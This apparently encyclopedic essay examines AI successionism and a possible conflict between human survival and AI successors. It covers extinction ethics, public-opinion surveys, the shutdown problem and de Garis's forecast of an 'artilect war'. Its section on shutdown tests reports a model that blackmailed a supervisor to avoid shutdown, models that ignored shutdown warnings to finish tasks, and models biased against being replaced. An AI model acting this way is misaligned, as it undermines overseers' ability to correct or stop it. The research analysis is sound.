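# Replacement of humanity by advanced AI: the conflict between human survival and machine successors

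## What it would mean for AI to succeed humanity

Advanced AI could replace humanity by taking the place humans now hold in the world, whether as the ones who decide its future or as the ones whose lives give it value. Some AI developers think humanity should let this happen. When a journalist asked about AIs wiping out humanity, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest award, replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

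Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. Sigal Samuel (2026), in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, described an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York, with people from the AI companies Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. Attendance does not show agreement, although the organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, told one dissenting speaker that most people in the room disagreed with him. Other developers reject the idea, at least in public. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that his company wanted to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them". The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, took this as an attempt to calm a public worried about layoffs. How many developers hold the successionist view was openly disputed that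 year.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) applies the word "successionist" to ideologies that present replacement as some mixture of desirable, heroic and inevitable. The claim that replacement is inevitable is a prediction. Some people believe it but do not welcome the outcome, so they are not successionists in the sense defined above.

The word "successor" is also ambiguous. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes between newly built machines and "posthumans", who begin as human beings and then merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. In Torres's account, the machines would displace humanity much as an invasive species displaces the natives of an island. Torres says many people in Silicon Valley want to become posthumans but strongly object to being displaced by machines. The conflict argument below concerns newly built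 AI, though parts of it also apply to posthumans.

### The conflict argument

If successionists are right about what AI will become, or if they act as though they were, the survival of humans and the interests of machines could collide. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Humans want the human lineage to continue.
2. Advanced AI may act to preserve itself.
3. Humans and advanced AI may need the same resources, or may threaten each other's existence.
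4. Developers who see AI as humanity's successor may not side with humans.

It follows that humans and advanced AI could come into conflict over survival, and that humans could not count on everyone who builds AI to protect them. Three of the four premises contain the word "may", so even if all four are true, they show only that such a conflict is possible, not how likely it is.

The human lineage in premise 1 is the biological descent that links present people to future people, together with the culture they hand down along it. One can want this lineage to continue without a grand theory of the species' importance. Lenman (2002) argued in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter, from an impersonal standpoint, when humanity disappears. But people want successors who will think about them and their work, in the same way that they want children, and Lenman considered this wish reasonable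 and even virtuous. The wish is enough to support the premise, but an AI might conceivably satisfy it too, since heirs who remember us need not be human. Hans Moravec's phrase "mind children" raises the question of whether an AI could count as a descendant at all.

Most people would very probably say they want the human lineage to continue. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, writes that of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth, roughly 8.3 billion do not want a digital superintelligence to take over. This is rhetoric and not a poll, and we cannot tell from what people say they want how hard they would fight for it.

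Premise 2 is about a survival drive, a disposition to act so as to keep existing. Evolution gives animals this drive, and training might give it to an AI. An AI could also adopt it as a means to some unrelated goal, since it cannot pursue any goal once it is switched off. A survival drive differs from a survival interest, which is a stake in continuing to exist that counts morally. A simple program that copies itself whenever a user tries to delete it would show a survival drive, but deleting it would presumably not wrong it. The conflict argument requires only the drive. The first case below covers evidence on whether humans and AI systems strive to preserve their own kind, which tests premises 1 and 2 together.

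The conclusion depends most on premise 3, because two parties that both want to survive can coexist as long as neither needs what the other has. In the essay on successionism, Torres argues that this peace would not last, because once posthumans ran the world, biological humans would be useless to them and would keep consuming finite resources that the posthumans could use for purposes they thought better. Torres therefore considers the "coexistence view", on which superior successors arrive and humans remain, "totally implausible" as a forecast, and distinguishes it from the "replacement view", on which the successors take humanity's place entirely.

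That seems too quick, because Torres assumes that successors would keep humans around only if humans were useful, yet people protect many things that are of no use to them. A civilisation that had spread beyond Earth could also support a few billion humans with a tiny part of its resources. Successors determined to use every available atom for a single purpose would not spare even that. Whether humans survived would therefore depend largely on what the successors valued, and not on scarcity alone. Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over machine successors tests premise 3 in its most extreme form.

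Premise 4 is about people, and it affects who would try to prevent a conflict between humans and machines, though one could begin without it. Samuel recounts that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not agree that digital minds should take over. Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species alone. If the accusation is fair, a developer who takes the human side simply because it is human makes a moral mistake, and one who stays neutral avoids it. The premise can be tested against the quarrel between Page and Musk, the writings of Sutton and of the effective accelerationism movement, and the 2026 dispute over who may hand humanity's future to AI.

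The four premises don't settle whether humans or AIs ought to give way. Answering that requires knowing which of them are moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake, as a human infant's do. If no AI ever becomes a moral patient, defending humanity against AI would be morally similar to defending it against a flood. If some AIs do, both sides have something to lose, and having existed first would not be enough to justify putting humans ahead of them.

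### Control succession and experiential succession

"AI takes over" can describe two different outcomes. In control succession, AI steers the future instead of humans, whether or not humans survive. In experiential succession, AI replaces humans as the beings whose lives make the world matter, so no humans need remain.

Teslo (2026) gives an example of control succession in *Handing over humanity*. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that he expected humanity, after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), to live permanently under the rule of a machine that would, with luck, be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. The scenario document *AI 2040* contains a more cheerful version, called Plan A. Torres, a hostile critic of the document, summarises the plan as one in which people willingly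 hand over all power to AI systems that they trust to be virtuous, and the AIs then build a utopia for them.

Suppose a kindly AI government works well, and people are healthy and rich, raise families, make music, and never die before their time. They might still have given up control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and then to achieve them reliably. People under such a government might get nearly everything they want while setting few of the goals themselves. If the AI was going to provide those things whatever anyone asked for, getting them is no sign of control.

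Chin and colleagues add that an entity in control must be able to reset its goals as well as set them. By this standard, succession in Plan A happens at the handover, when the humans who chose the first goal, a good future, give up the power to choose again. They are no longer in control after that, even if the AI carries out the original instruction perfectly.

On the same account, control also comes in levels. A couple living under AI rule might decide where to live and how to bring up their children, but have no say in whether their city goes to war or how many people the planet should hold. Control succession may therefore have no sharp starting point. It also requires more than humans losing control. Chin and colleagues point out that if AI disrupts human institutions badly enough, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, in which case there would be no successor.

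According to Samuel, Faggella argued for experiential succession at the symposium by comparing consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to the torch that happens to be carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further and experience bliss that no human could dream of, he suggested, we should let it. Someone who accepts this comparison would think that a galaxy full of AI minds leading splendid lives, but with no humans, lacked nothing that matters.

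An objection to this, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), is that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. If that is right, there is no neutral total of cosmic value that humans must increase at their own expense. But AI minds, once they existed, would be someone too, and could make the same argument on their own behalf. The objection therefore gives humans a reason not to volunteer for replacement, but no reason to disregard machines that are already conscious.

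Neither kind of succession implies the other. The contented humans under AI rule have undergone only control succession. AI is in control, but human lives still give the world its value, and the AI that governs them need not be conscious. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines a darker example, a paperclip maximizer whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills all humans and converts the rest of the galaxy into paperclips without ever being conscious. AI then controls everything, but the flame, in Faggella's terms, has gone out because no one remains whose life could go well or badly.

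In the reverse case, humans would keep their governments but create many billions of conscious AI minds, whose joys and sufferings would come to far outweigh their own. The world would still matter if the last human died, so the AIs would have replaced humans as the beings on whom its value depends. Humans would continue to make all the decisions, however. Arguably, they could stay in control even after dying out, if they left a charter that the AIs had no power to amend.

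### Going extinct and being extinct

Experiential succession permits human extinction, and people disagree about what would be bad about that. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, begins by distinguishing going extinct, the process by which a species dies out, from being extinct, the state that follows, much as dying differs from being dead. Two people might agree that extinction by pandemic would be bad, but for different reasons. One may be thinking only of the suffering and early deaths of some eight billion people, while the other may also be thinking of everyone who would otherwise have lived later.

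That second group could be very large. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that if humanity lasts another ten million years, 500 trillion people could live on Earth over that time. This assumes that about five billion people are alive at a time and that each lives for a century, so ten million years would span 100,000 generations.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second prevents any future people from existing. Torres's three positions on extinction differ over what happens when the last human dies.

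- **Equivalence views.** Extinction is bad only through the harm of dying out. Things get worse with each death and then stop getting worse, because no one is left to suffer from humanity's absence.
- **Further-loss views.** Extinction is bad through the harm of dying out and also for what is lost afterwards. At the last death the situation suddenly becomes much worse.
- **Pro-extinctionist views.** Being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most people who think so still condemn any method of getting there that kills or coerces.

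The three positions diverge when human extinction does no harm. In one such case, people freely decide, one by one over a century or so, to have no more children. They all live full and comfortable lives alongside a thriving AI civilisation, and the last human dies in old age.

Someone with an equivalence view would find nothing bad in humanity fading out voluntarily and painlessly. The existence of an AI civilisation would not change that judgement unless the AIs had helped cause the fading out. If they had manipulated people into childlessness, for example, it would not be voluntary. Painlessness would also be hard to achieve, since the last generation would grow old knowing that no one was coming after them, and that knowledge could cause despair.

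Further-loss views give no single answer, because their holders disagree about what is lost. Total utilitarianism, for example, holds that we should bring about the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On this view, the fading out of humanity is a loss exactly when the well-being that future humans would have had is greater than any well-being the AIs gain from humans being gone. If the AIs gain none, losing any positive amount of human well-being makes the world worse, however well the AIs are doing. But if the AIs take over the resources that humans would have used and get more well-being out of them, their gain can exceed the human loss, and a total utilitarian would have to call the fading out an improvement. If the AIs are not moral patients and feel nothing, no well-being remains after humans are gone, even if AI industry thrives.

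Other holders of further-loss views care about humanity itself. Several theorists believe that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, apart from what it produces. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against this view. If humanity does have final value, its end would be a loss however many happy machines replaced it, although a large enough gain elsewhere might still outweigh that loss. Someone who mainly regrets unfinished projects, such as a complete science of the universe, has less to mourn in this example because the AI civilisation might finish them.

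Pro-extinctionists would also disagree about AI succession. A radical environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of the biosphere would first want to know how the AIs were treating it. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, also by Torres, describes efilism, a movement with perhaps a few hundred adherents who want all sentient life to end because of the suffering in it. They could welcome human extinction, but they would object to a civilisation of conscious machines for the same reason they object to other sentient life. A successionist who considers AI the better carrier of value would welcome both human extinction and the AI civilisation that followed.

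Such a successionist might also deny that humanity had died out. Torres notes that some philosophers use "humanity" to mean *Homo sapiens* together with any successors of comparable moral status, biological or not. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could vanish next century without human extinction having occurred, provided machines with that status remained. Finneron-Burns likewise argues in *'Humanity'* that the case for preventing extinction depends on what the word means and on what we value in the thing it names. Torres calls anyone who would let *Homo sapiens* disappear in this way a pro-extinctionist. The label fits people who say they want the species replaced. It fits less well those who want humans and posthumans to live together, because they say they do not want the disappearance that Torres predicts.

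## Do humans and AI systems strive to preserve their own kind?

The first two premises of the conflict argument are that humans want the human lineage to continue and that advanced AI may act to preserve itself. Each premise needs its own evidence, because evolutionary biology does not support a general law that every kind of thing strives to preserve itself, even for animals.

### Natural selection and the good of the species

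A gene spreads when the animals carrying it leave more copies of it than their rivals leave of other versions, and most of those rivals belong to the same species. Natural selection therefore does not generally favour behaviour for the good it does the species, although people often explain animal behaviour that way. Suppose a gene made its carriers sacrifice themselves for the species. Every animal would benefit, including the many without the gene, but only the carriers would make the sacrifice, so the gene would probably disappear eventually.

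Sacrifice for relatives is different, because relatives tend to share genes. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping others will spread when *rB > C*, where *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so a gene for helping a sister spreads if she gains more than two offspring for each one the helper gives up. For first cousins *r* is 1/8, and the cousin would have to gain more than eight. For two strangers of the same species *r* is close to zero, so almost no benefit is large enough. Hamilton's rule can explain why a parent would run into a burning house for a child, but it gives no reason to expect a similar drive on behalf of eight billion strangers.

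Some biologists once thought that animals act for the good of their group. In 1962 the ornithologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that the population does not exhaust its food. He reasoned that groups that bred without restraint would starve, leaving the groups that restrained themselves. He even interpreted the huge evening gatherings of starlings as a way for the birds to gauge their numbers and adjust their breeding.

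The American biologist George C. Williams attacked this reasoning in 1966. In a flock of restrained breeders, a bird that raised as many chicks as it could would leave more descendants than its neighbours, and those descendants would inherit the habit. Restraint would therefore disappear within the flock, usually long before the whole flock starved. Williams also thought that biologists should not explain a trait by the good of the group when advantage to the individual would explain it just as well. For example, suppose a pair of birds can find enough food for five chicks. If they hatch five, they may raise them all, but if they hatch eight, each chick gets too little food and perhaps only three survive. A bird that stops at five seems to be holding back for the good of the flock, but it is leaving as many descendants as it can. Another ornithologist, David Lack, had proposed this explanation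 of clutch size in 1954.

Most biologists sided with Williams, though the argument never quite ended. The ant biologist E. O. Wilson later argued that competition between groups had shaped the social behaviour of humans as well as insects. Even if he was right, such competition would not produce a drive to preserve the species, because the competing groups are bands or colonies of the same species. Selection between them would favour loyalty to one's own band, sometimes at the expense of other humans.

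Falling birth rates provide a rough test of whether people have an instinct to keep the species going. If they did, we might expect rich and healthy populations to have at least enough children to replace themselves, and many do not. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to hold steady without migration, and more than half of the world's countries are now below that. In South Korea the rate fell to about 0.7 in 2023, which would make each generation roughly a third the size of the one before. Evolution seems to have given people a desire for sex and an attachment to their own children, and contraception lets them satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

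But this check is limited because there are over eight billion people and the number is still rising, so a couple in Seoul who decide against a second child have no reason to think they are endangering humanity. Their decision is evidence against an automatic instinct to preserve the species, but it is little evidence of what they would want or do if the species were visibly about to end.

### How bad people think human extinction would be

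If the wish in premise 1 is not an instinct, people must acquire it through attachment to particular people and to a culture, or by thinking about it. Psychologists have tried to measure it with surveys. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. Respondents' average rating of how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented was 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

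The harder question is what people think is bad about it. Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two nuclear wars. Their respondents considered three outcomes:

- A: There is no catastrophe.
- B: A catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- C: A catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

The researchers lowered Parfit's 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery seem more plausible, and did not mention nuclear war because they saw no reason to specify the kind of catastrophe. Most respondents ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked those respondents whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. Someone who cares mainly about the victims should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future would naturally choose the second, because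 only C ends that future. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Few people found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers then gave each of several new groups a different version of the description. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked A best and C worst.

| What respondents read about | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
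|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A catastrophe that kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| A catastrophe that makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| The first version, with a reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| The first version, with a very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The oddest result is that more people treated extinction as a special loss when the species was zebras than when it was humans. Schubert and colleagues think respondents feel strongly for human victims and so focus on the deaths, but care less about individual zebras and so notice the loss of the species. If that is right, the attachment people show in the human version is mostly to other people, and only secondarily to humanity as something that continues through time.

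The sterility version is closest to the peaceful fading out in which people stop having children, except that here the childlessness is forced. Nobody is killed, but fewer than half of the respondents in either country found the end of humanity uniquely bad. In the American sample, that share was only slightly higher than in the first version, and the difference could have been chance.

Describing a very good future had the largest effect. Respondents read that, if humanity survived, it would go on for a very long time without war, crime or depression, and that people would be much happier than they are today. This raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from about a fifth to two thirds or more. Part of the increase came from drawing attention to the future at all, as the reminder did, but the promise that the future would be good also had a considerable effect. Among people whose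 main cause was reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 who saw the first version and gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad without any such prompt.

The experiment offered no successors, so it cannot settle whether people would mind extinction less if happy machines replaced humanity. A successionist might argue that they would. If people mind extinction more when the lost future would have been happy, perhaps they care about happiness, which machines could supply. But in the version with the very good future, the description of outcome C also included the statement that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever", which would not be true if AIs preserved that knowledge and culture. We cannot tell from these answers whether a respondent was mourning the happiness, the culture, or the absence of humans. Under AI succession, humans could disappear while happiness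 and culture continued.

In a later set of surveys, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about humans going extinct within the next hundred years. In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent called it a bad outcome, 7 to 9 per cent called it good, and the rest said it was neither. The reasons that respondents endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. On average, they considered even a painless extinction bad, though less bad than a painful one. Many people therefore seem attached to the human lineage, beyond any sympathy for the last generation.

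When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be the highest priority of governments and society. But when a different sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

People rank preventing extinction this low even though they do not think extinction is very unlikely. The median American put the chance this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese respondent at 15 per cent. They said the risk would have to reach medians of 30 and 40 per cent before preventing it became the top priority. In a further experiment by Coleman and colleagues, having people first think about a risk to a city of one million lowered the median threshold from 20 per cent to 9.5 but did not change their priorities.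 People seem to want humanity to continue without giving its survival the overriding priority one might expect from a survival instinct.

### What people say about being replaced by AI

Extinction by an unnamed catastrophe differs from replacement, and public opinion about replacement is easier to find for control succession than for experiential succession. The most direct evidence comes from a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 American adults, which asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI.

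Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", which looks correct on the question of who should be in charge. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because answers to questions about unfamiliar futures depend heavily on the wording. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, also attacked an earlier Blue Rose poll on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, noting that the poll's last slide was about which AI rhetoric increased support for Democrats. This does not show that the later poll is biased.

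Other polls have found similar unease. Americans surveyed by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, gave "replacement" and "extinction" among their top reasons for not developing it. Some who chose "replacement" may have been thinking of their jobs. In September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

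As Coleman and colleagues also found, many more people are concerned about the risk than treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. The title is a little unfair to these voters, since they can care about extinction without ranking AI above the cost of living.

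A person could give the majority answer to all of these questions and still accept experiential succession. They might hate to live under an AI government but not mind if, in a thousand years, the last humans chose to have no children and conscious AIs carried on. To test for this view, a pollster would have to describe flourishing AI successors and a painless end for humanity, then ask whether anything had been lost. Until someone does, the polls support premise 1 mainly as a claim that people want to stay alive and in charge. The quarrel between Page and Musk raises the separate question of whether people are right to favour their own species.

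### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that self-preservation is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI able to plan would tend to pursue it whatever it was built to do. This is the usual argument for premise 2, and it applies even though an AI lacks the evolutionary history that gave animals a fear of death. Bostrom called goals like self-preservation "convergent", and researchers now call the general idea instrumental convergence.

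An AI that cared only about finishing a task would make its own shutdown less likely if it could, even if it attached no value to its own existence. Suppose it has a month to sort a company's invoices and will certainly finish if it stays on. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first, its chance of finishing is 70 per cent. Reducing the chance of a shutdown to 10 per cent raises its chance of finishing to 90 per cent. The same arithmetic applies if the task is curing a disease or proving a theorem.

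*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when an agent will interfere with its own shutdown. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. The theorem rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain standard ways and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed, while an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get it pressed.

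An AI with an instrumental survival drive tries to survive only because doing so helps it achieve its goal. This drive doesn't imply loyalty to its own weights, and still less to AI as a kind. If an AI that sorts invoices cares only about getting the job finished, and learns that a newer model would finish it faster and more accurately, it has a reason to bring about its own replacement. Two AIs with incompatible goals would have the same reason to disable each other as they would to disable a human who stood in their way.

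Thorstad thinks the argument from instrumental convergence has further gaps. An AI may have many goals at once, and some of them could conflict with survival. If it also values doing what people want, then a request to shut down changes which action is best, even though staying on would help with another goal, such as processing invoices. Thorstad also disputes Thornley's assumption that an agent's preferences ignore how it gets what it wants. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but it prefers to drop it once its owner asks. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop.

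These objections seem right, and they weaken the argument, but they do not refute premise 2. Thorstad argues against the much stronger claim that it will be hard to build competent AIs that let people shut them down when they are about to cause an existential catastrophe. Premise 2 says only that advanced AI may act to preserve itself. This is true if some AIs will have goals that outweigh their respect for a shutdown request and developers cannot be sure in advance which ones.

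### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

Since 2025 researchers have been able to test this on real systems. In one experiment, which Anthropic described when it released Claude 4, the model had access to fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor intended to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is a very clear case of self-preserving behaviour, but the scenario was contrived. It presented the model with both a threat and a means of blackmail, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply have continued the plot. Even if that is the explanation, the same behaviour outside a test could harm a real supervisor.

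Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a less dramatic test, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive to date. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

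Those figures are less alarming given that the models had been told to finish the problems, and nothing in the first version of the test said that complying with the shutdown mattered more. When the user told the models to comply, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent under a clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted their work. It fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

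In the original experiment, the models might have resisted shutdown because they were trying to survive, or because it would stop them from finishing the task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to determine which explanation was right. The team kept the stronger instruction and told three leading models exactly how to comply, and resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the team instead told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to avoid deletion should have resisted more after hearing this, so the result strongly favours the task explanation, at least for those three models.

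The behaviour could still cause harm. An AI that ignores a shutdown to finish its work is doing what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and this would count as a survival drive in the conflict argument. But the drive is weak if it disappears when the instruction is explained properly. The main exception is Grok 4, which Thorstad notes was already thought to be unusually unsafe. All the models in these tests are at least a year old, and newer ones could be better or worse.

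A different test produced evidence that is harder to explain by confusion. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how strongly deployed models resist being replaced by an upgrade. When the researchers labelled the successor a "competitor", the bias against replacement rose by 5 percentage points. When they described it as a fine-tuned version of the deployed model (the same model after additional training), the bias fell by 8.7 points in ordinary models and by 16.5 points in models that reason at length before answering. Reminding the models to be honest, helpful and harmless made no real difference. Some bias remained even when the researchers explicitly told the models to accept replacement.

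In the paper's interpretation, models resist replacement that breaks their identity, but resist less when the successor seems to be a later stage of themselves. This would be the closest thing so far to a machine caring about its own lineage. But the models may have absorbed advice that a sensible human might also give, that updating a system one already uses is safer than switching to a rival's product. This does not explain why some bias remained after a direct order to accept replacement, so the paper's interpretation cannot be dismissed. The two explanations would need to be tested separately.

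Whichever is right, the "competitor" result gives no sign of solidarity among AIs. The competitor was also an AI, and the models were more opposed to giving way to it. Premise 2 and the evidence on shutdown and replacement concern an AI preserving itself. The conflict argument becomes considerably more frightening if AIs would also protect one another against humans, but one cannot infer that from a model defending its own position.

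Models can also be deliberately trained to show self-preserving behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on example answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the AI is asked "Are you alive?" and answers that it is not alive biologically, then explains why shutting it down would be a loss. A contrasting version removed the AI's personal stake but still recommended, on practical grounds, leaving it running. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, such as shutdown, replacement and migration, and another AI scored each conversation from 1 to 10. The models trained on the answers with a personal stake showed the strongest self-preservation.

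This makes it difficult to treat a model's words as evidence of what it has at stake. If a developer can train a model to plead eloquently for its survival by giving it enough examples, then a model that does so spontaneously may have learned to from stories about doomed robots in its ordinary training data. The plea might still be sincere, in whatever sense applies. Humans fear death because of evolution, and we don't conclude from this that their deaths don't matter. But we have independent grounds for thinking that a human is someone who can lose something, and for AI those grounds are still disputed.

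### What survival would mean for a model

Even if a model had an interest in surviving, it is not obvious what would satisfy that interest. When a person dies, the body, the memories and the stream of experience all end at about the same time, so we rarely have to ask which of them mattered. For an AI, the counterparts of these can end at different times. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it responds. A developer can copy them exactly and run thousands of copies at once, each in a different conversation. Ending one conversation, or even switching off every copy, leaves the weights intact as long as someone keeps the file.

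If a model survives as long as its weights exist, its survival costs very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Humanity could preserve every major model for less than the price of one modest building. Some developers have begun preserving their models. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said that it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, so the policy is partly an attempt to remove their motive for doing so.

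Storing a model may not be enough to spare it. If doctors froze a healthy woman indefinitely, with a guarantee that she would never decay but no plan to revive her, she would probably not feel that they had saved her life. Most of what she wanted from survival was to go on doing and experiencing things, which she can't do while frozen. By the same reasoning, a stored model has been spared only if someone is likely to run it again, and running a large model takes expensive chips and electricity for as long as it continues. A promise to keep the file is worth something because it leaves revival possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ever run again.

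The models' behaviour does not consistently show what they would be trying to preserve. In *Shared SFT Lessons*, the trained models cited the loss of accumulated context, familiarity with their users, working relationships and unfinished work. Most of that is not in the weights, so archiving them would not save it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias*, models were more willing to give way to a fine-tuned version of themselves, whose weights are different. If there is a self in either case, it seems to be something like a character or a role that a successor could take over, and a developer might satisfy it by passing on the notes and letting the next model finish the job.

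A developer can stop an AI for a century and restart it exactly as it was, but if no humans were born for one long generation, the species would die out. So if both had an interest in survival and only one could be active for a while, humans would lose far more from a pause than the AIs, which would only be delayed. The comparison would favour humans less if the AIs' interest was in continuous activity, or if there were vast numbers of them and the pause had no end date.

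Premise 1 holds in the sense that many people sincerely care about humanity's survival, though they weigh it against healthcare and schools, and their concern owes little to any instinct to preserve the species. Premise 2 holds only for some models in some conditions. Those models often acted to preserve themselves for the sake of a task, and better instructions often stopped them. Neither the instrumental argument nor the tests show that a model has anything to lose. A serious conflict would therefore depend less on both sides wanting to survive than on what each needed to keep going, and Hugo de Garis expected the war to start over those needs.

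## Hugo de Garis's forecast of a war over machine successors

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted that a dispute over machine successors would kill billions of people late in this century. In his forecast, the first war is between people who want to build machines far more intelligent than humans and people determined to stop them before the machines exist.

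De Garis headed the Brain Builder Group at Utah State University when he wrote a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, and the finished book came out in 2005. By 2008 he was directing a four-year project at Xiamen University in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 small neural networks. He admitted that researchers like him were creating the problem and described himself as highly ambivalent about it. In 2000 he told the Discovery Channel that he was glad he would die peacefully in his bed, but that the war would probably destroy his grandchildren.

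### Artilects and the three camps

An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine with godlike intelligence. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis counted operations to estimate how far one could surpass a human. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with roughly 10,000 connections, and each connection carries at most about ten bits a second, so a brain processes at most about 10<sup>16</sup> bits a second. A hand-held computer that stored one bit on every atom and could switch each atom in a quadrillionth of a second would process about 10<sup>40</sup> bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many.

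De Garis expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but they did not. He knew that raw speed was not enough for intelligence and relied on brain science to supply the rest, but the AI systems of the 2020s came mainly from training very large networks on data, with little help from that field. His forecast of a war could still come true despite these mistakes, because it depends only on people believing that machines are about to overtake them.

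De Garis thought this belief would divide humanity into three camps:

- **Cosmists** want to build artilects. They see humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being, and building that being is close to a religion for them.
- **Terrans** want to prevent artilects, because a sufficiently superior machine might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains.

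Cosmists don't necessarily want humanity to disappear, but they accept the risk that artilects will exterminate it, so many would be successionists or close to it. Terrans would call this supremely selfish, because Cosmists would be gambling with everyone's lives. De Garis expected engineers to evolve artilects instead of designing them part by part, so Terrans would also point out that nobody could predict what the machines would do. This worry has held up better than his hardware forecasts, since today's developers also train AI systems without knowing in detail how those systems will behave.

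Some Cyborgs hoped to end the dispute by having everyone become an artilect, which would leave no ordinary humans to protect. De Garis thought the Cyborgs would make it worse. He expected Terrans to see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and parents to be horrified to see their children turn into something alien.

### From disagreement to mass killing

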